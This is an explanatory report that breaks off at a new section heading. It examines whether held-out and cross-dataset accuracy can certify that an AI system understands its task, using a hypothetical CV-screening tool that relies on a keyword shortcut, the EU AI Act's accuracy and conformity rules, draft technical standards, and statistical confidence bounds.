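# Whether held-out and cross-dataset accuracy can certify what an AI system understands

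## What do held-out accuracy, cross-dataset accuracy and "understanding" mean?

Accuracy is the percentage of a system's answers that are correct. Developers usually publish it as evidence that an AI system works, after testing the system on examples for which people have already settled the right answer. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, which places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk, also relies on such percentages. But accuracy doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers, and a system can reach correct ones by a route that has little to do with its task.

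Suppose a company sells a tool that reads a job requirement and an applicant's CV and outputs either "meets" or "does not meet". The tool is hypothetical, but it resembles real ones. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that compares CVs with job descriptions and sorts candidates into "high fit" and "low fit". *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank applicants, but qualifies it with "allegedly".

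### Training data and held-out accuracy

Developers usually build such a tool from examples rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect examples with the right answers, and a program adjusts the tool's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. These examples are the training data. In the recruitment example, they come from 10,000 past applications to one staffing agency, each with a requirement ("certified forklift operator", "certified welder"), a CV and a recruiter's verdict. Real training data look similar. *ConFit* (2024), which presents a method for matching CVs with jobs, describes records that hold a CV, a job post and a label for whether the employer accepted the applicant for an interview.

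Testing the tool on these same 10,000 applications would overstate its accuracy. A program that only stored them would score 100% but be useless for the next applicant. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) explains that an error rate measured on the training data tends to be too low, because the same data is used both to build the classifier and to evaluate it. The remedy is to set some of the data aside for testing. If the company trains the tool on 9,000 applications and it gets 950 of the other 1,000 right, its held-out accuracy is 95%.

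Usually the developer picks the held-out examples at random from the same pile, so they come from the same agency, the same years and the same recruiters as the training examples. The law does not rule this out. Among the AI Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, testing data are data for "an independent evaluation" of the system before its sale or use, and the definition is silent on where they should come from. (The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left this definition alone.)

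Held-out accuracy can exceed 99%. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained simple word-counting classifiers to separate real news articles from fake ones. The real articles all came from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. After removing duplicates, Verma held out 7,766 of the remaining 38,826 articles. The best classifier labelled 24 real articles as fake and 44 fake ones as real, for 68 errors and a held-out accuracy of 99.12%.

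### Testing on data from elsewhere

Cross-dataset accuracy is the share of correct answers on a dataset collected separately from the training data. Researchers also call this kind of test external validation. For the recruitment tool, the separate dataset could be 1,000 applications to a different agency, with other recruiters and other kinds of vacancy. If the tool gets 780 of them right, its cross-dataset accuracy is 78%, and its held-out accuracy is still 95%.

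Verma ran a test of this kind with LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. On its 1,267 test statements, all three models that Verma transferred did worse than always answering "real", which would be right 56.35% of the time. Length may explain some of that failure, since the statements average about 18 words and the news articles about 415. Verma concedes that the test changed the source and the format at once.

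A developer with several datasets can go further and run a leave-one-dataset-out test. With five datasets, the developer trains on four and tests on the fifth, then starts again with a different one left out, until each has served once as the test. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, writes the score for dataset $D_i$ as

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = \mathrm{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right),$$

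where $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the classifier after training on every dataset except $D_i$. (The older leave-one-out method, which Lachenbruch and Mickey introduced in 1968, leaves out a single example at a time and so stays inside one collection.) The metric can be accuracy or anything else the developer chooses, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

### Accuracy and AUROC

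Accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If 95% of applicants fall short of the requirement, a tool that always outputs "does not meet" is 95% accurate. The mix can vary widely between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) runs the leave-one-dataset-out test on five collections of faces labeled for individual facial movements, and one movement is present in 59.4% of cases in one collection and 1.1% in another. A detector that always answered "absent" would be right 40.6% of the time on the first and 98.9% on the second.

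Partly for this reason, researchers often report AUROC (also written ROC-AUC or AUC) instead. Many detectors produce a score for each case, and the developer picks a threshold above which the answer counts as "yes". AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose the recruitment tool gives two qualified applicants the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two unqualified ones 0.7 and 0.2. The qualified applicant has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a qualified applicant with an unqualified one (0.6 against 0.7 is the exception), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

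On that scale, Verma's best word-counting classifier scored 0.9995 on the held-out articles, but the three models scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on LIAR, barely better than chance. Fomin found a smaller drop. A simple classifier that uses the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to flag malicious prompts scored 0.997 on held-out data and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one therefore rose from about 3 in 1,000 to about 88 in 1,000. The held-out sets came from only six of the datasets, so the two figures do not cover quite the same material. That can't explain much of the gap, because ordinary cross-validation over all the datasets gave 0.996.

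AUROC does not measure whether a classifier's decision threshold suits the data. When Verma tested the news classifier on topics absent from its training data, the AUROC stayed at 0.9872, yet about 30% of the articles it labelled fake were real. The classifier still ranked articles mostly correctly, but its threshold no longer fitted, partly because fake articles were much rarer in the new data. An employer using the recruitment tool acts on its "meets" and "does not meet" labels, so a good AUROC alone would offer little reassurance.

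### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but does not determine it. In the news collection, the name "Reuters" appeared in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, but it identifies the publisher, not whether the article is true. Verma deleted the name before training, so it did not contribute to the 99.12%. In one of the classifiers, the words that then had the most weight were "said" and the names of weekdays for real articles, and "video" and "featured image" for fake ones. A surface cue can therefore be a whole house style as well as a single word.

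A shortcut is a decision rule that uses surface cues and gives right answers as long as the cues hold. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy example with pictures of moons and stars. The two differ in shape, in number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and in position, which happened to match the type of object in that data. A rule based on any of these differences passes a test on pictures from the same source. People sort by shape, but a standard neural network trained on the pictures sorted by position.

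The recruitment tool could reach its 95% accuracy in the same way. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 held-out applicants meet their requirement and 500 don't, and the word "certified" appears in 475 CVs from the qualified group and 25 from the unqualified group. A tool that outputs "meets" whenever the CV contains "certified" gets 475 + 475 = 950 answers right without checking the requirement. This pattern can arise naturally, because certified welders mostly apply for welding jobs, while people without a certificate apply for all sorts of jobs. Of the 50 errors, 25 are qualified people who wrote "licensed" instead, and 25 are people with a certificate for another trade, such as a welder who applied to drive a forklift. Only the second group, 2.5% of the test, would show that the tool does not use the requirement.

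*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which deals with robots that act on a verbal instruction and a camera image, puts the difference in symbols. The intended behaviour is $\pi(A \mid U, T)$: the action $A$ depends on the instruction $T$ and on the visual information $U$ that the task needs. The shortcut is $\pi(A \mid U, Z)$, where an irrelevant cue $Z$ has taken the instruction's place. For the recruitment tool, $T$ is the requirement, $U$ is the applicant's actual qualifications and $Z$ is the word "certified". (The crude tool above is a little worse than the robot, since it drops $U$ as well.)

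Matching data make this kind of shortcut easy to miss. A thousand CVs and a hundred vacancies make 100,000 possible pairs, but *ConFit* notes that usually far fewer are labelled. If each welder's CV appears only with a welding vacancy, the tool can predict the verdict from the CV alone, and training does not push it to use the requirement.

### Two claims a provider can make

The company that sells the tool (the "provider" in the AI Act) can make a performance claim, that the tool is right in 95% of cases like those in the test. It can also make a claim of understanding, that the tool judges whether the applicant meets the stated requirement. A brochure would probably present the two as one claim. For the shortcut tool, the performance claim is true, at least for applications to the same agency, but the claim of understanding is false.

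"Understanding" needs a testable definition. In this report's working definition, a system understands the named content if its answer depends on that content, and does so in the way the content determines the right answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) applies the same standard to software that checks text against written rules, where a check is meaningful only if the verdict depends on the stated rule rather than on surface features of the case. Both conditions are necessary. The "certified" tool fails the first because its answers don't depend on the requirement. A tool that output "meets" whenever the requirement was short would satisfy the first but fail the second, because the requirement's length has no bearing on who qualifies.

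Castleman and colleagues reach a similar view from measurement theory. They ask that relevant qualifications influence which candidate a screening system picks and that irrelevant characteristics do not. When they gave language models pairs of CVs in which one candidate was plainly better qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 96% of pairs. Ignoring irrelevant characteristics seems to be harder, at least for smaller models. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested six setups of open language models. The setup that best identified stronger candidates, with a validity score of 0.781, still reversed 29.6% of its paired decisions when the same qualifications were presented differently. Its validity score therefore doesn't show that its decisions rest on competence alone.

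The definition is deliberately modest. A pocket calculator satisfies it for addition, since its output depends on the two numbers in the way they determine their sum, though few people would say a calculator understands addition in the everyday sense. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can understand in some fuller sense, and whether that would matter if its answers were always right, and the definition leaves both questions open. It also allows for partial success. If the tool uses the requirement properly for forklift drivers but ignores it for nurses, a claim that it understands the requirement should cover only forklift drivers.

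A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements before it goes on sale or into use. The difference between the two claims matters there because an assessor who accepts 95% accuracy as proof that the tool applies the employer's requirement would approve a tool that never uses that requirement, and applicants would be harmed.

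## How do the EU AI Act and its technical standards use accuracy?

The AI Act makes accuracy a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes recruiting or selecting people, in particular filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The company behind the recruitment tool will therefore have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, document how it met them, and carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the tool. The Act states these requirements in general terms. Technical standards should supply the detail, including ways of measuring accuracy, but most are still drafts.

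### Accuracy in the text of the Act

The main rule is Article 15. Its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three throughout their lifecycle (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with the July changes marked). Robustness here means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15 does not define accuracy or set a minimum figure. A score of 95% might be appropriate for sorting job applications but far too low for a component that stops a lift, and the provider is the first to judge what level is appropriate.

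Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage, but not to produce, benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities (the public institutes responsible for units of measurement). Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, which go to the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. For the recruitment tool, the declaration could be a single line, such as "accuracy 95%, measured on 1,000 applications".

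Article 13 requires the instructions for deployers to give the accuracy they can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. If the company has measured the tool's 78% accuracy at a second agency, it knows that a change of agency lowers accuracy and has to disclose this. A company that never ran the second test would be at fault only if an authority considered the drop foreseeable. Similarly, if the developers have noticed that the tool relies on a shortcut, such as responding to the word "certified", the instructions should warn that it may reject qualified people who write "licensed". Article 13 doesn't require developers to look for shortcuts, and those who haven't looked have little to disclose.

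Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but a natural reading is a pass mark that allows for chance. With 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%, so the tool would clear a threshold of 93%. This interval allows for chance in which 1,000 applications were drawn from the agency's records. It doesn't allow for a change of agency, and a tool that relies on a shortcut that works throughout the agency's records will pass however large the sample is.

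### Test data and the presumption in Article 42

Article 10 sets criteria for the data that providers use to train, validate and test an AI system. Validation data are used to adjust the system during development. If the system is not trained on data, the criteria apply only to the test data. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. Under paragraph 4, they must also take account of the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, to the extent that the purpose requires it.

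Paragraph 2 of Article 10 lists what the provider's data practices must cover, such as the origin of the data, the labelling, possible biases and gaps. It also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. For the recruitment tool, the provider would have to write down the assumption that a recruiter's "meets" records a comparison of the CV with the requirement. Doing so may well lead the provider to wonder whether a program could predict the verdict from the CV alone, but Article 10 doesn't require the provider to check this or to use test data from a separate collection.

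Article 42(1) gives providers another reason to use data from the intended setting. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the specific setting of its intended use is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). If the company sells its tool only to the agency that supplied the 10,000 applications, both the 9,000 training examples and the 1,000 held-out ones reflect that setting, so the presumption applies. But "certified" predicts the verdict in these data, so a system that relies on this shortcut can score 95% on the held-out examples and still be presumed to comply.

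Article 42(1) concerns whether the test data match the place of use, not why the answers are right, and it would be unfair to call that a flaw. The right data for estimating how well a tool will perform at a given agency come from that agency, and a random sample of them gives a better estimate than anything collected elsewhere. A company that sells to many agencies could hardly argue that one agency's records reflect them all, so it would need broader data, which would probably reveal the drop to 78%.

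The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so the provider still has to show that the data are representative under Article 10(3) and that accuracy is appropriate under Article 15. Article 42 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Article 10 will not apply to any high-risk system before December 2027, so for now providers have no Article 10(4) duty for the presumption to cover.

### The technical file and the people who check it

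Before sale, the provider must draw up the technical documentation described in Annex IV. Under point 2(g), it must describe the validation and testing procedures, the data and their main characteristics, and the metrics for accuracy and robustness. It must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Point 3 covers the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for particular groups of people. Under point 4, the provider explains why the chosen metrics are appropriate for the system. For the recruitment tool, the file might contain a signed report of 950 correct answers out of 1,000 and a note that plain accuracy isn't misleading because half of the test applicants met the requirement. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

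Article 43 determines who reads this file, and the answer depends on the kind of system.

For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, a provider who has applied harmonised standards may either assess the system itself or use a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of one, it must use a notified body, although common specifications can stand in for missing standards. For AI in products already covered by their own European safety law, such as medical devices or lifts, the assessment follows that law and includes the AI Act's requirements. According to the recitals of the July amendment, a product does not need an outside assessment merely because it contains a high-risk AI component.

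For the other seven areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit scoring and migration, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then issues a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility. No outsider tests the system or examines the data during this procedure, so the staff who assess the recruitment tool would be reading a test report signed by their own colleagues.

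The notified-body procedure in Annex VII is much more thorough. Where relevant and necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It may require further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can gain access to the trained model, including its parameters. An assessor with these powers could test whether a system uses a given input, which a score can't show, but Annex VII leaves the choice of tests to the assessor. The Commission can extend the procedure to the other areas of Annex III by delegated act, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

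A national authority can still make a reasoned request, and the provider must then demonstrate that its system conforms and hand over the documentation. The authority would be looking at the same file, including the 95% figure.

### What the Act contains on understanding

Articles 9 to 15 and Annexes IV, VI and VII contain no requirement to show that a system's answers depend on the content that ought to determine them. In Article 14, the word "understand" refers to the people who oversee a high-risk system. Providers must deliver the system so that these people can properly understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A provider can meet this duty with a system that understands nothing, as long as its overseers know what it can and can't do.

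There is still an indirect link, because oversight under Article 14 is limited by what the provider knows about the system. An HR manager can't know that the tool ignores the job requirement if the provider doesn't know it. If the provider has only a held-out score, the manager will learn that the tool is right 95% of the time but not which 5% of cases it gets wrong.

Annex IV, point 2(b), requires a description of the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. For a program with hand-written rules, this would show what decides the answer. For a trained system, a provider can truthfully describe the architecture and training objective without knowing that the model learned to look for the word "certified". Article 13 also mentions information that helps explain the output, but only where the system has the technical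 capability to provide it.

The rules on bias could expose some shortcuts. If most of the qualified people who write "licensed" instead of "certified" qualified in another country, the tool's errors would fall mainly on them, and the examination for discrimination under Article 10 might detect this. It would miss a shortcut whose errors were spread evenly. Article 15(5) might expose others, since it requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make the model err. An applicant could create such an input by adding "certified" to a CV without holding any certificate. Whether an applicant counts as an "unauthorised third party" is debatable, and the provider could reply that the applicant simply lied. But a tool that compared the certificate with the requirement would not give a forklift driver applying for a forklift job a higher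 score for falsely claiming to be a certified welder.

The most promising argument against relying on plain accuracy comes from the Act's definitions. Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the use that the provider specifies in promotional and sales materials. If the company promises in its brochure that the tool judges each applicant against the employer's own requirement, that promise is arguably part of the intended purpose, and the metrics under Article 9 have to suit it. Plain accuracy on the agency's old records might then be an inappropriate metric, because the tool can score 95% without using the requirement. The company would answer that the purpose is to sort applicants correctly, and that the figure shows the tool does so. Both readings fit the text. Under internal control the company also chooses the metrics, so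 its own reading will probably prevail in practice unless a standard, a court or an authority requires the other.

### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It left the accuracy requirement unchanged but delayed the date from which providers must meet it. The articles on classification, on requirements and on providers' and deployers' obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary from another law firm, lists employment among the fields with the December 2027 date, so that date applies to the recruitment tool. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026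 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

Late standards were one cause of the delay. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the second recital that standards bodies were late in preparing the technical solutions that providers need, and that member states were late in setting up their governance and conformity assessment frameworks. Together these had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

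A further exemption covers high-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant date, which come under the Act's rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the company sells its tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it may never have to declare an accuracy figure under Article 15. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

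### How a standard acquires legal force

Technical standards are normally voluntary, but conforming to some of them has a legal effect under Article 40. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because it is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity.

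The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the standards, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from 2021. Experts from industry, universities and civil society write the draft, while Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After the standards bodies publish the standard, the Commission reviews its substance against the Act and publishes its reference in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the legal provisions. An annex maps each legal requirement to a clause of the standard. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, two of which are accuracy and robustness.

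International standards don't get this status automatically. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would still have to show that it complies with Article 17.

Suppose the Official Journal one day cites an accuracy standard that requires only suitable metrics on representative test data. A system that met the standard would be presumed to have an appropriate level of accuracy. An authority that suspected that the recruitment tool ignored the job requirement would have to prove non-conformity with Article 15, and it would struggle, because the tool's accuracy at that agency is 95%. The contents of the standards therefore matter a good deal for claims of understanding, even though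 nobody wrote the standards with such claims in mind. A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but Annex IV then requires a detailed description of the solutions it adopted instead.

### The state of the standards

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards portal, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development as of July 2026. Few of the published documents directly concern the Act's requirements. The table gives the latest recorded status of the documents relevant to accuracy. In document numbers, "prEN" means a draft European standard, "DIS" a draft international standard, and "TS" a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard.

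| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system for the AI Act | Published |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Draft of March 2026; under development in July |
| ISO/IEC DIS 23282 | Evaluation of language processing systems | German edition of the draft published 4 September 2026 |
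| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Classification performance | Published; successor under development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | Under development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | Under development in July 2026 |

The published quality management standard, EN 18286, covers how the provider's organisation works. It supports Article 17, which requires written procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting, so a company could follow the standard fully and still measure the wrong thing. Publication also gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed the standard and it has been cited in the Official Journal.

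The general standard on accuracy is one of the newest projects on the list. The committee once planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of prEN 18229, a framework for trustworthy AI. By July 2026 the Luxembourg sheet listed logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part on accuracy. Part 4, on accuracy, appears in *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, with a start date of 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness. The computer vision draft of March 2026 refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but that part now covers transparency.

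StandICT.eu, an EU-backed programme for standards experts, gives an abstract of Part 4 in its entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to the abstract, Part 4 covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the accuracy of AI systems in any sector, and is meant mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. The entry includes no draft text, so the public can't yet tell whether Part 4 will only list accuracy metrics or will also cover what the test cases must contain.

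From 4 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 is just under sixteen months. In that time the drafters would have to finish Part 4, put it out for comment and publish it, and the Commission would have to review it, if providers of recruitment tools are to have a cited accuracy standard on the day their duties begin. (The start date may overstate the problem, because the drafters can presumably reuse text from the old Part 2.)

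CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that their technical boards adopted at a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, aimed at making key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not name, before passing them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go through the public enquiry, when national members and other interested parties can comment. If the outcome of the enquiry is positive, there is no formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are held for the next version of the standard.

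Skipping the vote makes it harder to fix a gap in a draft. Suppose a national member objects during the enquiry that an accuracy standard would let a system pass by shortcuts alone. If the draft is approved anyway and skips the vote, the objection can't change the published version, and providers who follow that version could rely on it once the Official Journal cites it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure temporary, argue that the urgent demand for AI standards justifies it, and promise to begin work on the next versions immediately after publication. The decision is understandable, since a missing standard leaves providers without guidance, but any gap will have legal effect for as long as the first version stands.

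### What the computer vision draft measures

CEN and CENELEC's members sell their standards and most of their drafts, but a free sample of the computer vision draft, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), contains the full contents list and the text up to the middle of clause 6. Clause 6 defines the evaluation methods in 39 entries after its introduction, from accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to the Pearson correlation coefficient. (Precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and F1 combines the two.) Many entries are specific to images. Intersection over union, for example, measures how well a predicted box fits the real object by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover.

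According to the draft's scope clause, the metrics give "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not on their own guarantee stable performance in every deployment context. Users should choose and interpret them in light of the intended context and the consequences of an error. The draft also recommends test data that are statistically representative of real-world conditions, with a suitable balance of classes and conditions and consistent, validated labels. This advice is useful against overreading a score, but it addresses whether performance will last, not what produces that performance.

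Under one mandatory rule, users must apply balanced accuracy or a similar correction when some classes are much more common than others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on each class. The rule easily catches a tool that always answers "does not meet", because that tool gets every unqualified applicant right and every qualified one wrong, so it scores only 50% however few applicants qualify.

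Adding metrics such as precision and recall would not catch the shortcut. The "certified" tool was right about 475 of the 500 applicants in each group, so its balanced accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 95%. These metrics are all calculated from the number of right and wrong answers in each group, so a tool that did compare CVs with the requirement but made the same number of mistakes in each group would get identical figures.

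Expected calibration error, another of the 39 entries, also takes account of how confident a system is. The evaluator sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by the confidence that the system attached to them, and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Lower is better. Suppose the "certified" tool attaches a confidence of 95% to every answer. All 1,000 answers then fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.95, and the error is zero. The tool is perfectly calibrated on this test, and it still hasn't used the requirement.

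The draft includes the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by running both through an existing neural network and measuring how far apart the resulting statistics are. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. It is mainly used to judge generated images, but the draft also mentions using it to assess "domain gap", usually between the training data and the data from actual operation. A large distance would give a provider reason to doubt that a held-out score will carry over to the place of use. But the distance describes only the data, and a system could still rely on a shortcut that happens to work in both collections.

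The other part is a category called semantic evaluation, for tasks such as captioning a picture or answering a question about it. "Semantic" here means that the evaluator checks whether the system's answer has the same meaning as a reference answer, even if the wording differs. If the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the reference answer is "yellow", a system that answers "yellow" is marked correct whether it used the picture or relied on what colour bananas usually are. The evaluation can't distinguish between these two systems unless the test includes a picture of a green banana.

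Clause 8 of the draft covers the resources for an evaluation, including the size and diversity of test data. Clause 7 matches metrics to tasks. Neither clause is in the free sample, and the contents list doesn't show whether either has a rule for cases like green bananas.

The European computer vision draft doesn't define accuracy, precision, recall or F1 itself. It refers to an international document, ISO/IEC 4213, with a dash in place of the year, which in ISO practice marks an edition that hasn't been published yet. The 2022 edition is a technical specification on classification performance. The revised edition will also cover regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation.

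### What the language processing draft covers

The recruitment tool reads text, so ISO/IEC DIS 23282 is closer to its case. DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) provides the contents list, in German, for this document of about 117 pages. Clause 6 covers automated metrics, including accuracy, precision, recall and F1, edit distances (how many changes turn one text into another), metrics that compare word sequences, and metrics that rely on other trained models. It then covers protocols for human judges and criteria for classifying quality and errors. Clause 7 assigns methods to general types of task. The recruitment tool would fall under categorisation, for which the contents list gives accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Clause 8 covers dozens of specific tasks, from recognising the language of a text to lip reading.

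No heading in the list mentions ablation, paired or contrasting inputs, or baselines that see only part of the input. The word "diagnostic" occurs once, in the diagnostic rhyme test, where listeners hear a word and choose between two rhyming candidates. This method does use pairs with a single difference, but it tests whether people can make out the speech, and no heading applies the idea to how a system interprets text. The headings under "semantics and meaning" cover technical tasks such as extracting terms, finding the senses of a word and language modelling, and include no test of whether a system understands what it reads.

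Headings are weak evidence that something is absent, because the clauses on error criteria or question answering might recommend a paired test without mentioning it in a heading. The page numbers are slightly stronger evidence about test data. Subclause 10.2, on test data, and the next subclause, on computing resources, both begin on page 116, so the test data requirements in 10.2 take up less than a page. Domain adaptation, the transfer of a system to a new kind of text, also gets less than a page.

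A metric only compares answers with a key, on cases the evaluator has chosen, so whether the shortcut shows up in the score depends on those cases. Adding 25 applicants with a certificate for the wrong trade would hardly lower the score, but adding 500 would clearly lower it. A requirement on the choice of test cases would therefore do more to expose shortcuts than a fortieth metric. If the European drafts contain such a requirement, it may well be in prEN 18284, the dataset standard that the computer vision draft cites for further information, or in the accuracy part of prEN 18229. It could also be in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing or the conformity assessment framework in prEN 18285. The Luxembourg sheet gives only the titles of these documents, which are broad enough to include tests that deliberately change an input and record the effect on the answer.

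## What does a high held-out score prove?

A high held-out score is evidence that a system will make few errors on future cases from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the company behind the recruitment tool tests it on 2,000 held-out applications and the tool gets 1,920 right, or 96%. The company wants to know the tool's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all the applications the agency could receive. It can't calculate that figure exactly from the test, but it can estimate a range.

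### The statistical guarantee

If the company draws the test applications independently from everything the agency receives, the uncertainty depends only on the score and the sample size. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{2000}} \approx 0.0044.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 95.1% to 96.9%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy, so the tool will probably get between 3% and 5% of future applications wrong.

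This interval is an approximation. A more cautious bound, Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any sample size $n$. With $p$ for the true accuracy and $\hat{p}$ for the measured one,

$$P\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For 2,000 cases, the chance that the score is off by more than about 3 points is at most 5%.

Both calculations use only one fact about the tool, the number of answers it got right, so they apply equally well to a tool that searches for a single word and one that compares certificates. This is a strength, because an assessor can bound the error rate of a system that nobody can explain.

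*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the guarantee as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. A tool can therefore meet it while failing on most of a small group. If 100 of the 2,000 applicants are nurses and the tool gets only 40 of them right, it can still reach 1,920 correct by getting 1,880 of the other 1,900 right.

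### The conditions behind it

The test cases must come from the same source as the future ones. The guarantee only covered the first agency, so the tool's 78% at a second agency doesn't contradict it, even though that score is far below the interval. The cases also have to be independent. If the 2,000 applications came from 200 people who each applied ten times, they would provide much less evidence than applications from 2,000 different people.

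Test cases must not also appear in the training data. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 applications are copies of training examples, and the tool gets them all right because it has stored them. Its accuracy on the 1,600 new ones is then 95% (1,520 correct), not 96%. In the fake-news collection, Verma found that 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training data when duplicates were not removed. Removing them lowered one classifier's F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9865. The drop is small because the classifier did nearly as well on new articles, and it could be larger in a harder task. Verma's search found only exact copies, so lightly edited ones may remain.

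The company should also use the test set only once. If it tries 100 versions of the tool on the same 2,000 applications and reports the best score, some of that score is luck. A Hoeffding bound that covers all 100 versions allows an error of about 4.6 points, compared with 3 for a single version.

Finally, the labels must be correct. The tool agreed with the agency's recruiters 96% of the time, but it was right that often only if the recruiters were right.

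### When the labels are wrong

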